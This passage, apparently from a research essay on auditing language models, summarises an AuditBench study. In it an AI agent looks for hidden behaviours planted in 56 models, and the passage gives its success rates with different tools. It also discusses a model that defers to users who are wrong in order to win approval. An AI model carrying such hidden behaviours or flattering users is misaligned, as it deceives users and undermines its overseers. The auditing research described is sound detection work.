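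Audits often aim only to find the dispositions. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the right behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that examined or altered the model's activity helped with some models but did less well overall.

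For many purposes, describing the behaviour is enough. If a model defers to users who are wrong, its developers need to know, whatever the reason. But the reason affects how the model will respond to a user who hates flattery. If it defers to gain approval, it should start disagreeing with this user once it learns that they dislike flattery, whereas if it defers only out of habit, it will keep agreeing.
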